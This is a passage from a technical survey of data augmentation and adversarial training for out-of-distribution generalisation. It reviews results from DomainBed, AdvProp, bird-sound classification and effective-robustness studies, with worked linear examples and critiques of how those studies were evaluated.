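Researchers have also tried to get invariance from the training objective, by penalising differences between the model's representations of different domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. Carefully implemented, ordinary empirical risk minimisation matched the best results on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for model selection, since settings are usually chosen by accuracy on data from the training domains and may work poorly on new ones.

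DomainBed provides evidence against many specialised objectives but little evidence about augmentation, because its protocol fixes the augmentation, the pretrained network and the number of training steps across methods. The comparison therefore shows what an objective adds to training that already uses augmentation.

Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary training is hard to beat with a generic objective. Of the three methods they tried that align domains without augmentation, none improved on ordinary training by more than half a point on any dataset, and all three were slightly worse on Camelyon17. But their targeted augmentation for Camelyon17, designed around the fact that hospitals stain tissue differently, gained 25 points over ordinary training. This limits how far one can generalise the DomainBed result.

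*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) used DomainBed to compare a new method with 18 others. The experiments also showed that the released code and random seeds do not reproduce the published results, because they search different settings. This makes the exact scores harder to check, but it doesn't show that the ranking was wrong.

### Augmentation, extra data and filtering for text

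A sentence has no equivalent of a small rotation, and changing one word can reverse its meaning. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of changing the training data. Their two text tasks are natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and question answering, in which it finds the answer within a passage.

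The augmentation makes random edits such as replacing words with synonyms. For question answering, the paper describes such edits to the question in its account of the experiment but lists generated questions in a summary table. The filtering method, AFLite, trains simple classifiers on small subsets and discards the examples they classify easily, on the theory that those examples contain shortcuts. Gokhale and colleagues kept the hardest 10%.

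| Training data | Inference, ordinary test | Inference, ten shifted tests | Questions, ordinary test | Questions, six shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 89.6% | 61.7% | 63.8% | 32.9% |
| With additional datasets | 87.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| With augmentation | 87.2% | 63.1% | 63.8% | 32.4% |
| Filtered to 10% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 49.6% | 21.4% |

The average gains on the ten shifted inference tests came mainly from the three tests in HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that assume shared words imply shared meaning. Augmentation raised the ten scores by a total of 14.0 points, 13.7 of them from HANS. Filtering raised them by a total of 40.1 points, with a gain of 40.6 on HANS and a small net loss on the other seven tests. Filtering seems to have weakened one shortcut, which helped only on the tests built to expose it, and it lowered the score on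 ordinary data by 27 points.

In question answering, training on five additional datasets raised the average score on shifted tests by almost ten points, while augmentation lowered it by 0.6. The 0.6-point drop may be noise. The additional datasets probably helped because passages from more sources are more likely to resemble those in the shifted tests. Random edits to a question don't make the training passages more like biomedical abstracts or school textbooks.

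Gokhale and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested them on coloured digits, synthetic digits and photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy was 46.0% with ordinary training and 68.7% with RandConv. RandConv passes each image through a randomly chosen filter, which changes colours and textures but largely keeps shapes, and penalises predictions that differ between versions of the same image. It combines augmentation with consistency regularisation, although Gokhale and colleagues classify it as debiasing, and it targets the features that change in the test sets. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 33.9% to 55.0%. Random filters don't turn handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers, so at least part of the gain seems to come from invariance to colour and texture.

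Filtering lowered average accuracy on shifted digits to 33.7%. The smaller dataset explains only part of the loss, because randomly chosen training sets of the same size did better than the filtered one. Filtering also reduced adversarial robustness on all three tasks. On the digits, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy both rose as the training set grew, but a larger training set could improve both without either causing the other.

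### Editing a text so that its label changes

All the augmentations so far keep the original label. In counterfactual augmentation, an editor instead changes as few words of a text as possible to flip its label. Changing "a gripping film" to "a tedious film" makes a positive review negative but leaves the genre, the length and the actors' names the same. Training on both versions, each with its correct label, should discourage the model from relying on the features that the edit left unchanged.

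A linear example shows both the benefit and the danger of augmentation. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each review have three features that all equal $y$ in the original data: $x_1$ (an adjective), $x_2$ (a description of the plot's effect on the audience), and $x_3$ (the genre). The first two are core features and the third is spurious. The minimum-norm fit has weights $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$.

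Now an editor flips the label of each review by changing only the adjective. In the edited copies, $x_1$ equals the new label and the other two features equal its opposite. Fitting both sets requires

$$w_1+w_2+w_3=1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1-w_2-w_3=1,$$

and the smallest solution is $(1, 0, 0)$. The edits have removed the spurious feature. They have also removed $x_2$, a genuine sign of the reviewer's opinion, because the editor never touched it.

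Whether this helps depends on the later reviews. If they express opinions through adjectives, $x_2$ is absent, and the genre now suggests the wrong label, the original model gives a score of zero and the retrained model is always right. If they contain no telling adjectives and the genre is random, the retrained model gives every review a score of zero. The original model is right when the genre agrees with the label and gives a score of zero otherwise, so it is right 75% of the time if a coin flip decides the label when the score is zero.

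Collecting more edits of the same kind would not help. The editors would have to vary which core features they change, and they can only change features they notice. In the linear theory, an edit that flips the label marks every feature it leaves unchanged as spurious, so a narrow set of edits makes the augmentation misspecified even though each edited label is correct.

### Losses hidden in the averages

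An augmentation can improve accuracy on the training distribution while lowering it elsewhere. On BirdCalls, SpecAugment, which hides strips of the spectrogram, raised the score on the training microphones from 70.0 to 71.4 but lowered it on new ones from 27.8 to 22.8. The standard errors were about one point, so the drop on new microphones is unlikely to be chance. Mixup scored 74.0 on the training microphones and 26.3 on new ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that such methods also distort features the model needs, such as the call itself or the sounds of the region.

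Averages over corruptions hide losses in the same way. In Mintun and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 runs, Patch Gaussian lowered the average error on the dissimilar corruptions by 3.3 points but raised the error on one of them from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Augmentation can also lower accuracy on some classes while raising it on others, according to earlier work cited by Bouyahia and colleagues. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an augmentation that changes the colours of a photograph. It preserves the labels of most objects, such as lorries, but is misspecified for bird species that differ mainly in colour, because the altered picture of one species can look like another.

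Overall accuracy can hide such a loss. Suppose that an augmentation raises accuracy by 2 points on 950 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and lowers it by 20 points on the other 50. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 points, and a developer who looks only at that figure will keep the augmentation. If the model is then used where those 50 classes make up half of the images, the augmentation lowers its accuracy by 9 points.

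## Experiments with adversarial training

In data augmentation, the developer chooses which features to alter, while adversarial training finds them by search. The features found this way may not be the ones that change in later data, so a model can gain adversarial robustness without gaining out-of-distribution accuracy, or the reverse.

### The cost on the training distribution

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set, and a larger radius lowers it more. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, 2021) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and got 95.1% with ordinary training and 93.3% with max-norm adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 (one step on the pixel scale). Wang, Mo and colleagues (*Generalist++*, 2025) report 84.3% for a network of the same depth at the more usual radius of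 8/255.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, only on images attacked at a max-norm radius of 4/255. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% with ordinary training. Training on both original and attacked images still lowered the accuracy of four ResNets, an older family of networks, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in the smallest network.

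The perturbation radius is hard to choose. If accuracy on the training distribution falls steadily as the radius grows, a developer who tunes the radius on data from that distribution will set it to zero, even when a positive radius would raise accuracy after the shift.

### Small radii on corrupted images

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues point out that these researchers used existing robust networks, trained at radii chosen for defence against attacks, and never adjusted the radius. On CIFAR10-C, their own ordinary network scored 74.5%, averaged over the five levels of severity. Max-norm adversarial training raised the score to 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but lowered it to 73.8% at 8/255.

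*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared networks trained at a range of radii. A radius of 2 on the pixel scale gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR10-C for both architectures tested. The next best radius was 1 for the smaller network and 4 for the larger.

Kireev and colleagues also compared the method with plain Gaussian noise.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | CIFAR10-C |
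|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Max-norm adversarial, best radius | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| 2-norm adversarial, best radius | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Training with noise on every image does worse than adversarial training because the network overfits to the size of the noise. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel almost always has a length close to $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx2.8$, so the network trains almost entirely on a thin shell around each image. Its loss was lowest on test images with about that much noise, and higher on images with less noise or none. Adversarial training avoids this because the adversary maximises the loss over a whole ball, so it would choose points nearer the image if the loss were higher there.

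Adding noise to only half of the images fixes the problem, and noise augmentation then beats both kinds of adversarial training on average accuracy. Part of its lead comes from Gaussian noise being one of the test corruptions. The benefits of adversarial training are arguably more general. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, 2-norm adversarial training improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital), whereas adding noise to every image lowered accuracy on weather and digital corruptions.

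Kireev and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty that approximates adversarial training at small radii. It improved accuracy on corrupted images only a little, and they conclude that it can't explain the gains from adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman had found that a gradient penalty reproduces most of the adversarial robustness at small radii, so the equivalence seems to hold better for adversarial robustness than for accuracy on corrupted images.

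On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gain from adversarial training nearly disappears. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% after ordinary training, 47.7% after max-norm training and 48.4% after 2-norm training, using the best radius for each norm. These results add to the doubt about the 20-point gain that Yi and colleagues measured on the full ImageNet-C.

### Gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast

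Averages hide a regular pattern, which Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) traced to spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content and blur removes it, while fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

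The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The low-pass network has a filter in front that removes all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network is as accurate on unaltered images as Mądry and colleagues' network, which they trained at a max-norm radius of 8/255.

| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
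|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 108 | 98 | 89 | 64 |

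Adversarial training raises average accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points but worsens relative corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. On brightness changes, adversarial training raises the error from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, and this outweighs larger absolute reductions in error on other corruptions. Plain accuracy is the better measure for a developer who expects every corruption equally often.

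To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size but restricted its frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained adversarially or with Gaussian noise. Those two networks did far better than the ordinary one when the noise was high-frequency.

The linear theory suggests a reason. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, and a ridge penalty favours the directions in which the data vary most. Training against a 2-norm adversary or with random noise should therefore push a model towards low frequencies, regardless of what the label depends on. Results from the low-pass network support this explanation. Its filter restricts it to functions of the low frequencies, and without an adversary it had a higher average than the adversarially trained network and a smaller loss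 on unaltered images.

The frequency content of training noise doesn't fully explain which corruptions a network becomes robust to. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog lowers contrast in a way that depends on the image, an effect that independent noise with the same spectrum doesn't reproduce.

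### The position in 2025

Much of the recent work tries to recover the lost accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues train several copies of a network in parallel, one on original images and the others on images attacked under different norms. They average the copies' weights into a single network and periodically restart the copies from that average. With three copies and attack radii of 8/255 in the max norm and 128/255 in the 2-norm, this method raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 84.3% under standard adversarial training to 88.0%. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR10-C rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. In a larger network, the gains were 2.3 points on unaltered images and 4.8 on corrupted ones.

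The comparison on corrupted images includes no ordinarily trained network, so the size of the gain over ordinary training is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy at the most severe level of corruption. Yi and colleagues' ordinary network scored 57.8% at that level, which would make the improvement about 20 points. But the scores may be averages over all levels, because 75.2% looks high for the most severe level alone. Kireev and colleagues' network trained at the same max-norm radius averaged only 73.8% over all levels. Their ordinary network, which has the same depth as the smaller one in *Generalist++*, averaged 74.5%. If the new scores are also averages, the improvement would be three points, and the best 2025 method would do worse than training with a simple one-step adversary with a radius of 1/255.

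In the same results, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution accuracy are only loosely connected. Among the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the one from a method called RMC was the most accurate under the strongest max-norm attack, at 48.3%, but scored only 53.9% on CIFAR10-C. Another network scored 43.1% under the same attack and 75.9% on CIFAR10-C. The three methods with the worst corruption scores all target several norms at once. One of them scores 48.0% on a set of mildly perturbed images with the smaller network but 85.8% with the larger. A gap that wide suggests a fault in the evaluation, such as mismatched preprocessing, so the extreme scores deserve some caution.

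### Separate normalisation statistics

Xie and colleagues proposed another way to avoid the loss of accuracy. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal by its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Attacked images produce different means and variances from original ones, so a mixed batch gives statistics that suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for original and attacked images and shares all the other weights. At test time, the network uses only the statistics for original images.

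The table compares three ways of training a large network, EfficientNet-B7, at a max-norm radius of 4/255. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 difficult natural photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs with their textures replaced. Lower corruption error is better.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, corruption error | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 59.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
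| Original and attacked images, shared statistics | 85.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| Original and attacked images, separate statistics | 85.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 26.6% |

The two adversarially trained networks differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 4.3 on ImageNet-A, so better general accuracy does not fully explain the second gain. Adversarial training with shared statistics also beats ordinary training throughout the table, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the large network and the small radius, since earlier ImageNet experiments had used 16/255. Small networks gained less on ImageNet-A, and the smallest, EfficientNet-B0, improved by only 0.4 points.

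AdvProp restricts the deployed network only indirectly. The shared weights have to work with both sets of batch-norm statistics, but training uses adversarial examples only with the second set, which the deployed network doesn't use. Kireev and colleagues report similar accuracy on corrupted images from plain adversarial training with one set of statistics, after tuning the perturbation radius.

Each AdvProp training step takes about seven times as much compute as an ordinary one, because the five-step search takes five passes through the network and training on the original and attacked images takes two more. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply shortening training to compensate severely reduced AdvProp's accuracy, and redesigns the procedure to use close to the same compute as ordinary training.

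### From single birds to field recordings

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of natural shift than artificial corruptions do. Heinrich and colleagues trained on recordings made by pointing a microphone at one bird, then tested on continuous recordings from fixed sensors in the field, where species overlap and wind adds noise. They report mean average precision, which is a score averaged over species. For each species, the model ranks the five-second clips by its confidence that the bird is present, and the score is 1 if every clip with the bird ranks above every clip without it.

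The two networks receive each clip as a spectrogram, standardised to a variance of one, and the adversary can change every value by up to 0.1. Both have the same convolutional body, ConvNeXt. One has an ordinary output layer, and the other, AudioProtoPNet, classifies clips by their similarity to learned examples of each species' sound.

| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
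|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| North-eastern United States | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Europe | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Heinrich and colleagues report the rise from 0.38 to 0.42 as a relative gain of 10.5%. The control is good in most respects. Ordinary training used the same loss, optimiser and augmentations, including mixup, masking and background noise, so the gain comes on top of what was already a strong set. The team chose the radius on an eighth set of recordings that doesn't count towards the mean.

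However, the control switches off several things at once. The adversarial version minimises

$$\max_{v}\ \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i),y_i\big)+\ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,f_{\theta+v}(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ holds the network's weights. The second term is consistency regularisation with an adversarial copy. The maximum is over $v$, a perturbation of the *weights*, limited in each layer to 0.5% of that layer's norm. This adversarial weight perturbation favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights move slightly. Heinrich and colleagues also add random noise to the weights while searching for each $\delta_i$.

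A linear model shows why the weight perturbation matters. If an adversary can change $w$ by a fraction $\gamma$ of its length, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\gamma\|w\|_2}\big(y-(w+v)\cdot x\big)^2=\big(|r|+\gamma\|w\|_2\|x\|_2\big)^2.$$

This is the dual form for a 2-norm input adversary of radius $\gamma\|x\|_2$, so perturbing the weights alone can impose the same kind of penalty as perturbing the inputs.

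The results at different radii suggest which part of the method produces the gain. On the recordings used for tuning, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.56, but a radius of 0.001 already raised it to 0.53. A second version of the method, which searches for inputs that change the network's internal representation, reached 0.54 at a radius of 0.001 and did no better at larger radii. Yet an attack of the same kind and size left the ordinary network's score on those recordings essentially unchanged. Perturbations that weak are unlikely to explain a gain of seven points. Much of it probably comes from the weight perturbation, the noise in the weights or the consistency term, but testing this would require an experiment that switches them on one at a time.

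Adversarial robustness points the same way. Under a ten-step attack on the output at a radius of 0.05, half the training radius, every network's performance collapsed, including the adversarially trained ones. The networks had become better on new recordings without becoming robust at the size of perturbation they had trained on. (Training used only a one-step search.)

The gains also depend on the measure. ConvNeXt's average precision in the High Sierra Nevada rose by 0.01, but the share of clips where its most confident guess was right fell from 61% to 53%. Heinrich and colleagues trained each configuration five times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, so the scores don't include an estimate of the variation between runs. They also found that gains tended to be larger under larger shifts, with rank correlations of 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for the second version.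 With only seven datasets, neither correlation reaches the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### Greater reliance on backgrounds

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examine whether adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features, which the tests above do not measure. They prove that, in linear regression with separate core and spurious features, training against adversaries limited in the 1-norm or the 2-norm increases reliance on the spurious ones. Training against a max-norm adversary does so only if the spurious features have the larger scale. In their tests on five benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained image networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

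The dual norm suggests how this could happen. Suppose a cue changes $k$ pixels by $a$ each. To produce an output of one from the cue, a linear model needs weights whose dual norm is at least one divided by the cue's size in the adversary's norm. This minimum is $1/(a\sqrt k)$ for a 2-norm adversary and $1/a$ for a max-norm one. If the background covers four times as many pixels as the object and both change equally strongly, the minimum for the background is half that for the object under the 2-norm, and the same under the max norm. A penalty on the dual norm therefore pushes the model towards large cues, and in photographs the largest cue is often the background.

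This fits the frequency results, since backgrounds are mostly gradual changes in colour and brightness. It also limits what one can infer from AdvProp's gains on Stylized-ImageNet, because a network that relies less on texture may rely more on either the object's shape or the scene behind it.

In a later analysis, Wang, Pan and Wang also found no consistent benefit from 2-norm perturbations, and their max-norm result likewise depends on the relative strength of the two features.

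### Perturbations fitted to the shift

If a norm ball contains the wrong alterations, a developer can define the allowed set differently. Volpi and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, replace the fixed radius with a penalty on distance, measured in the network's last hidden layer, where two images of the same kind of object should be close even if their pixels differ. They search for images that raise the loss by more than the penalty, add these to the training set and repeat. They report better accuracy on unseen styles of handwritten and printed digits, and on simulated street scenes under unseen conditions.

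For a linear model on the hidden features, with a price of $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance, the search has a closed form:

$$\max_\delta\ \Big[(r-w\cdot\delta)^2-\gamma\|\delta\|_2^2\Big]=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-\|w\|_2^2}\,r^2 \qquad\text{if } \|w\|_2^2<\gamma.$$

If the squared norm of the weights reaches $\gamma$, the loss is unbounded whenever $r\ne0$. The penalty $\gamma$ therefore limits the size of the weights, and below that limit it multiplies each squared error. Examples that the model fits perfectly add nothing to the loss, and those with large errors move furthest.

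Kireev and colleagues also measure the size of a perturbation by how much it changes a network's internal activations, using a distance designed to match human judgements of image similarity. Their version of adversarial training perturbs several layers directly, which makes training much faster. Adding it to augmentations such as AugMix and DeepAugment further improved accuracy on corrupted images.

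Another approach makes many examples share one perturbation. A change of camera or hospital affects every image from that source in a similar way, whereas standard adversarial training gives each image its own alteration. Suppose that the examples in a group $g$ share a perturbation, and let $\bar r_g$ be their average residual. For linear regression, the worst average squared error in the group is

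$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} r_i^2+2\varepsilon\,|\bar r_g|\,\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

With one example per group, this is the dual form. With larger groups, positive and negative residuals cancel in the middle term. If the whole dataset shares one perturbation and the model has an intercept, the average residual at the optimum is zero, so the squared norm is the only penalty left. For a 2-norm adversary, this is exactly ridge regression with $\lambda=\varepsilon^2$.

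For example, take residuals of 0.5 and $-0.1$ in one domain and $-0.5$ and 0.1 in another, with $\|w\|_*=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Perturbation | Average residual used | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| One per example | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| One per domain | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| One for all the data | 0 | 0.04 |

Xin and colleagues use one perturbation per training domain. In the linear case, this adds a penalty when the model errs in the same direction throughout a domain, which happens when it relies on a feature whose relation to the label differs between domains. They derive the method from a similarity between adversarial training and objectives designed to find features with a stable relation to the label, and report gains under both diversity shift and correlation shift.

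Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, found that perturbing each image separately improves out-of-distribution accuracy very little, while shared perturbations remain useful at larger sizes. This may be because, according to the formula, a shared perturbation adds less loss at the same radius. Wang and colleagues also require the shared perturbation to have low rank, meaning that it is built from a few row and column patterns, as stripes or a gradual change in brightness would be. This rules out fine, irregular alterations. On DomainBed, their methods outperformed both ordinary training and separate perturbations. Ordinary training is a demanding baseline there, so an independent replication would be valuable.

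Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, find that models trained to work in unseen domains are still easy to attack, and they propose two training methods for adversarial robustness in a new domain. These methods restrict the model's behaviour around examples under both attacks and domain shift, but the paper measures success by accuracy under attack, so its results are weak evidence about accuracy on unattacked data.

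### Language models

Language models convert each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an adversary can change those numbers slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2019) introduced FreeLB, which takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and trains the model on the perturbed versions from each step. It improved scores on standard tests of language understanding, but the text in these tests mostly resembles the training data. Yi and colleagues' small gains from a similar method with BERT are better evidence for new kinds of text.

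Altinisik and colleagues (2023) compared training on perturbed embeddings with training on changed words in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. Changing the words gave more adversarial robustness, while perturbing the embeddings gave more accuracy on new, unattacked data. One likely reason is that replacing words can change a sentence's meaning, which makes the augmentation misspecified, while moving the embeddings slightly rarely does.

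Noisy-embedding fine-tuning, or NEFTune (Jain and colleagues, 2023), adds uniform random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. The noise in each value shrinks as the text gets longer, so the total perturbation is about the same size for short and long prompts. By Bishop's argument, this should penalise functions that change steeply with the embeddings. On open-ended requests, judges preferred the answers of the model trained with noise, while scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. The answers were also longer, and judges tend to favour longer answers, so the preference is weak evidence of better generalisation.

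Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations inside the model. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues (2024) tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with perturbing the inputs, it usually improved both performance on ordinary data and resistance to kinds of failure absent from training. The inner layers represent more abstract features, so a small perturbation there can correspond to a change that no small perturbation of the input would produce.

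As in kernel methods, however, altered features may not correspond to any input, so part of the restriction controls the model's behaviour where no data will ever fall. Heinrich and colleagues avoided this by altering the spectrogram and using the internal representation only to choose the alteration. In their experiments, this helped less on average than the ordinary method of choosing alterations that raise the loss. AudioProtoPNet's mean score rose to 0.41 instead of 0.42, and ConvNeXt's to 0.39 instead of 0.41.

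## Comparisons across many trained models

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one augmentation, but the gain may not appear with another network or another shift. Researchers therefore also test large numbers of trained networks on the same shifted datasets to see whether those that do well under one kind of shift also do well under others. These comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments, because published networks differ in size, training data and length of training as well as in augmentation.

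### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, calculate effective robustness in three steps:

1. Take networks trained without any special method for robustness. Measure each one's accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_1$, and on the shifted one, $\mathrm{acc}_2$.
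2. Fit a line $\beta$ that predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$.
3. For any other network $f$, subtract the prediction from the accuracy it actually achieves.

As a formula,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

They also define relative robustness, $\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is a network trained with some method and $f$ is the same network trained without it.

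Suppose three ordinary networks score 60%, 70% and 80% on the standard test set and 45%, 57% and 69% on the shifted one, so the line is $\beta(x) = 1.2x - 27$. The developer of the third network then retrains it in three ways.

| Network (invented numbers) | Standard | Shifted | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 69% | 69% | 0 | |
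| Adversarial training | 68% | 60% | 54.6% | +5.4 | −9 |
| Augmentation | 82% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 0 | +2.4 |
| More varied data | 84% | 77% | 73.8% | +3.2 | +8 |

Adversarial training lowers this network's standard accuracy by 12 points, which on the line corresponds to an expected loss of 14.4 points on shifted data. The actual loss is only 9 points, so effective robustness is positive, but the network would still have been more accurate on shifted data without adversarial training. Augmentation improves accuracy on shifted data only as much as the line predicts from the rise in standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues want a useful method to have positive effective robustness and also raise accuracy on shifted data, and in this example only the extra data does both.

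This straight line predicts an impossible negative accuracy for any network that scores below 22.5% on the standard test. Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting the line to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of to the accuracy $p$.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.86 for the original network to 0.87 for the augmented one, although both lie exactly on the line. The higher ratio therefore reflects an improvement in general accuracy, not robustness.

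### From synthetic to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness (mostly adversarial training or special augmentation) and 30 trained on much more data. Some of the conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with corruptions, style transfer or adversarial attacks. Others were natural shifts, which use unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original.

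Many of the specially trained networks had substantial effective robustness on corrupted or attacked images, but very little of it carried over to ImageNetV2. Among networks with a special method or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on corrupted images was 0.24, so each explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on adversarially attacked images was −0.05.

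Robustness to some individual corruptions, including brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than average robustness across corruptions did. But networks trained on those two corruptions did not have substantial effective robustness on the new datasets, so a corruption that is useful for predicting robustness is not necessarily useful for training.

Video was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues counted a network as correct on a video frame only if it was also correct on the similar frames among the ten before and ten after it. Adversarial training prepares a network for something close to this test, because the score depends on the worst of several small changes. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. However, their relative robustness was negative, at −8.5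 and −0.7 points for 50-layer networks, because the loss in ordinary accuracy outweighed the benefit, as in the invented example.

ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, was a clearer exception. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and an AdvProp network had 7.5. An adversarially trained network with a layer that removes noise from its internal features reached 22.7, and its relative robustness was 5.7. Renditions change textures more than shapes, so this result fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training makes networks less dependent on fine detail. The noise-removing layer may also have contributed to the network's robustness.

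ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a 50-layer network misclassified, so networks less accurate than that one score close to chance. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A large gain on ImageNet-A, such as the seven points AdvProp gained over ordinary training, can therefore come partly from a small improvement in general accuracy.

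### Confounding by training data and model size

Of the approaches Taori and colleagues compared, only training on extra data gave networks effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small and inconsistent. In the best result on ImageNetV2, a network trained on a Google collection of 300 million images reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23. The two differ in architecture, and the better one also used self-training, in which a network learns from labels assigned by another network. The comparison can't show which difference mattered.

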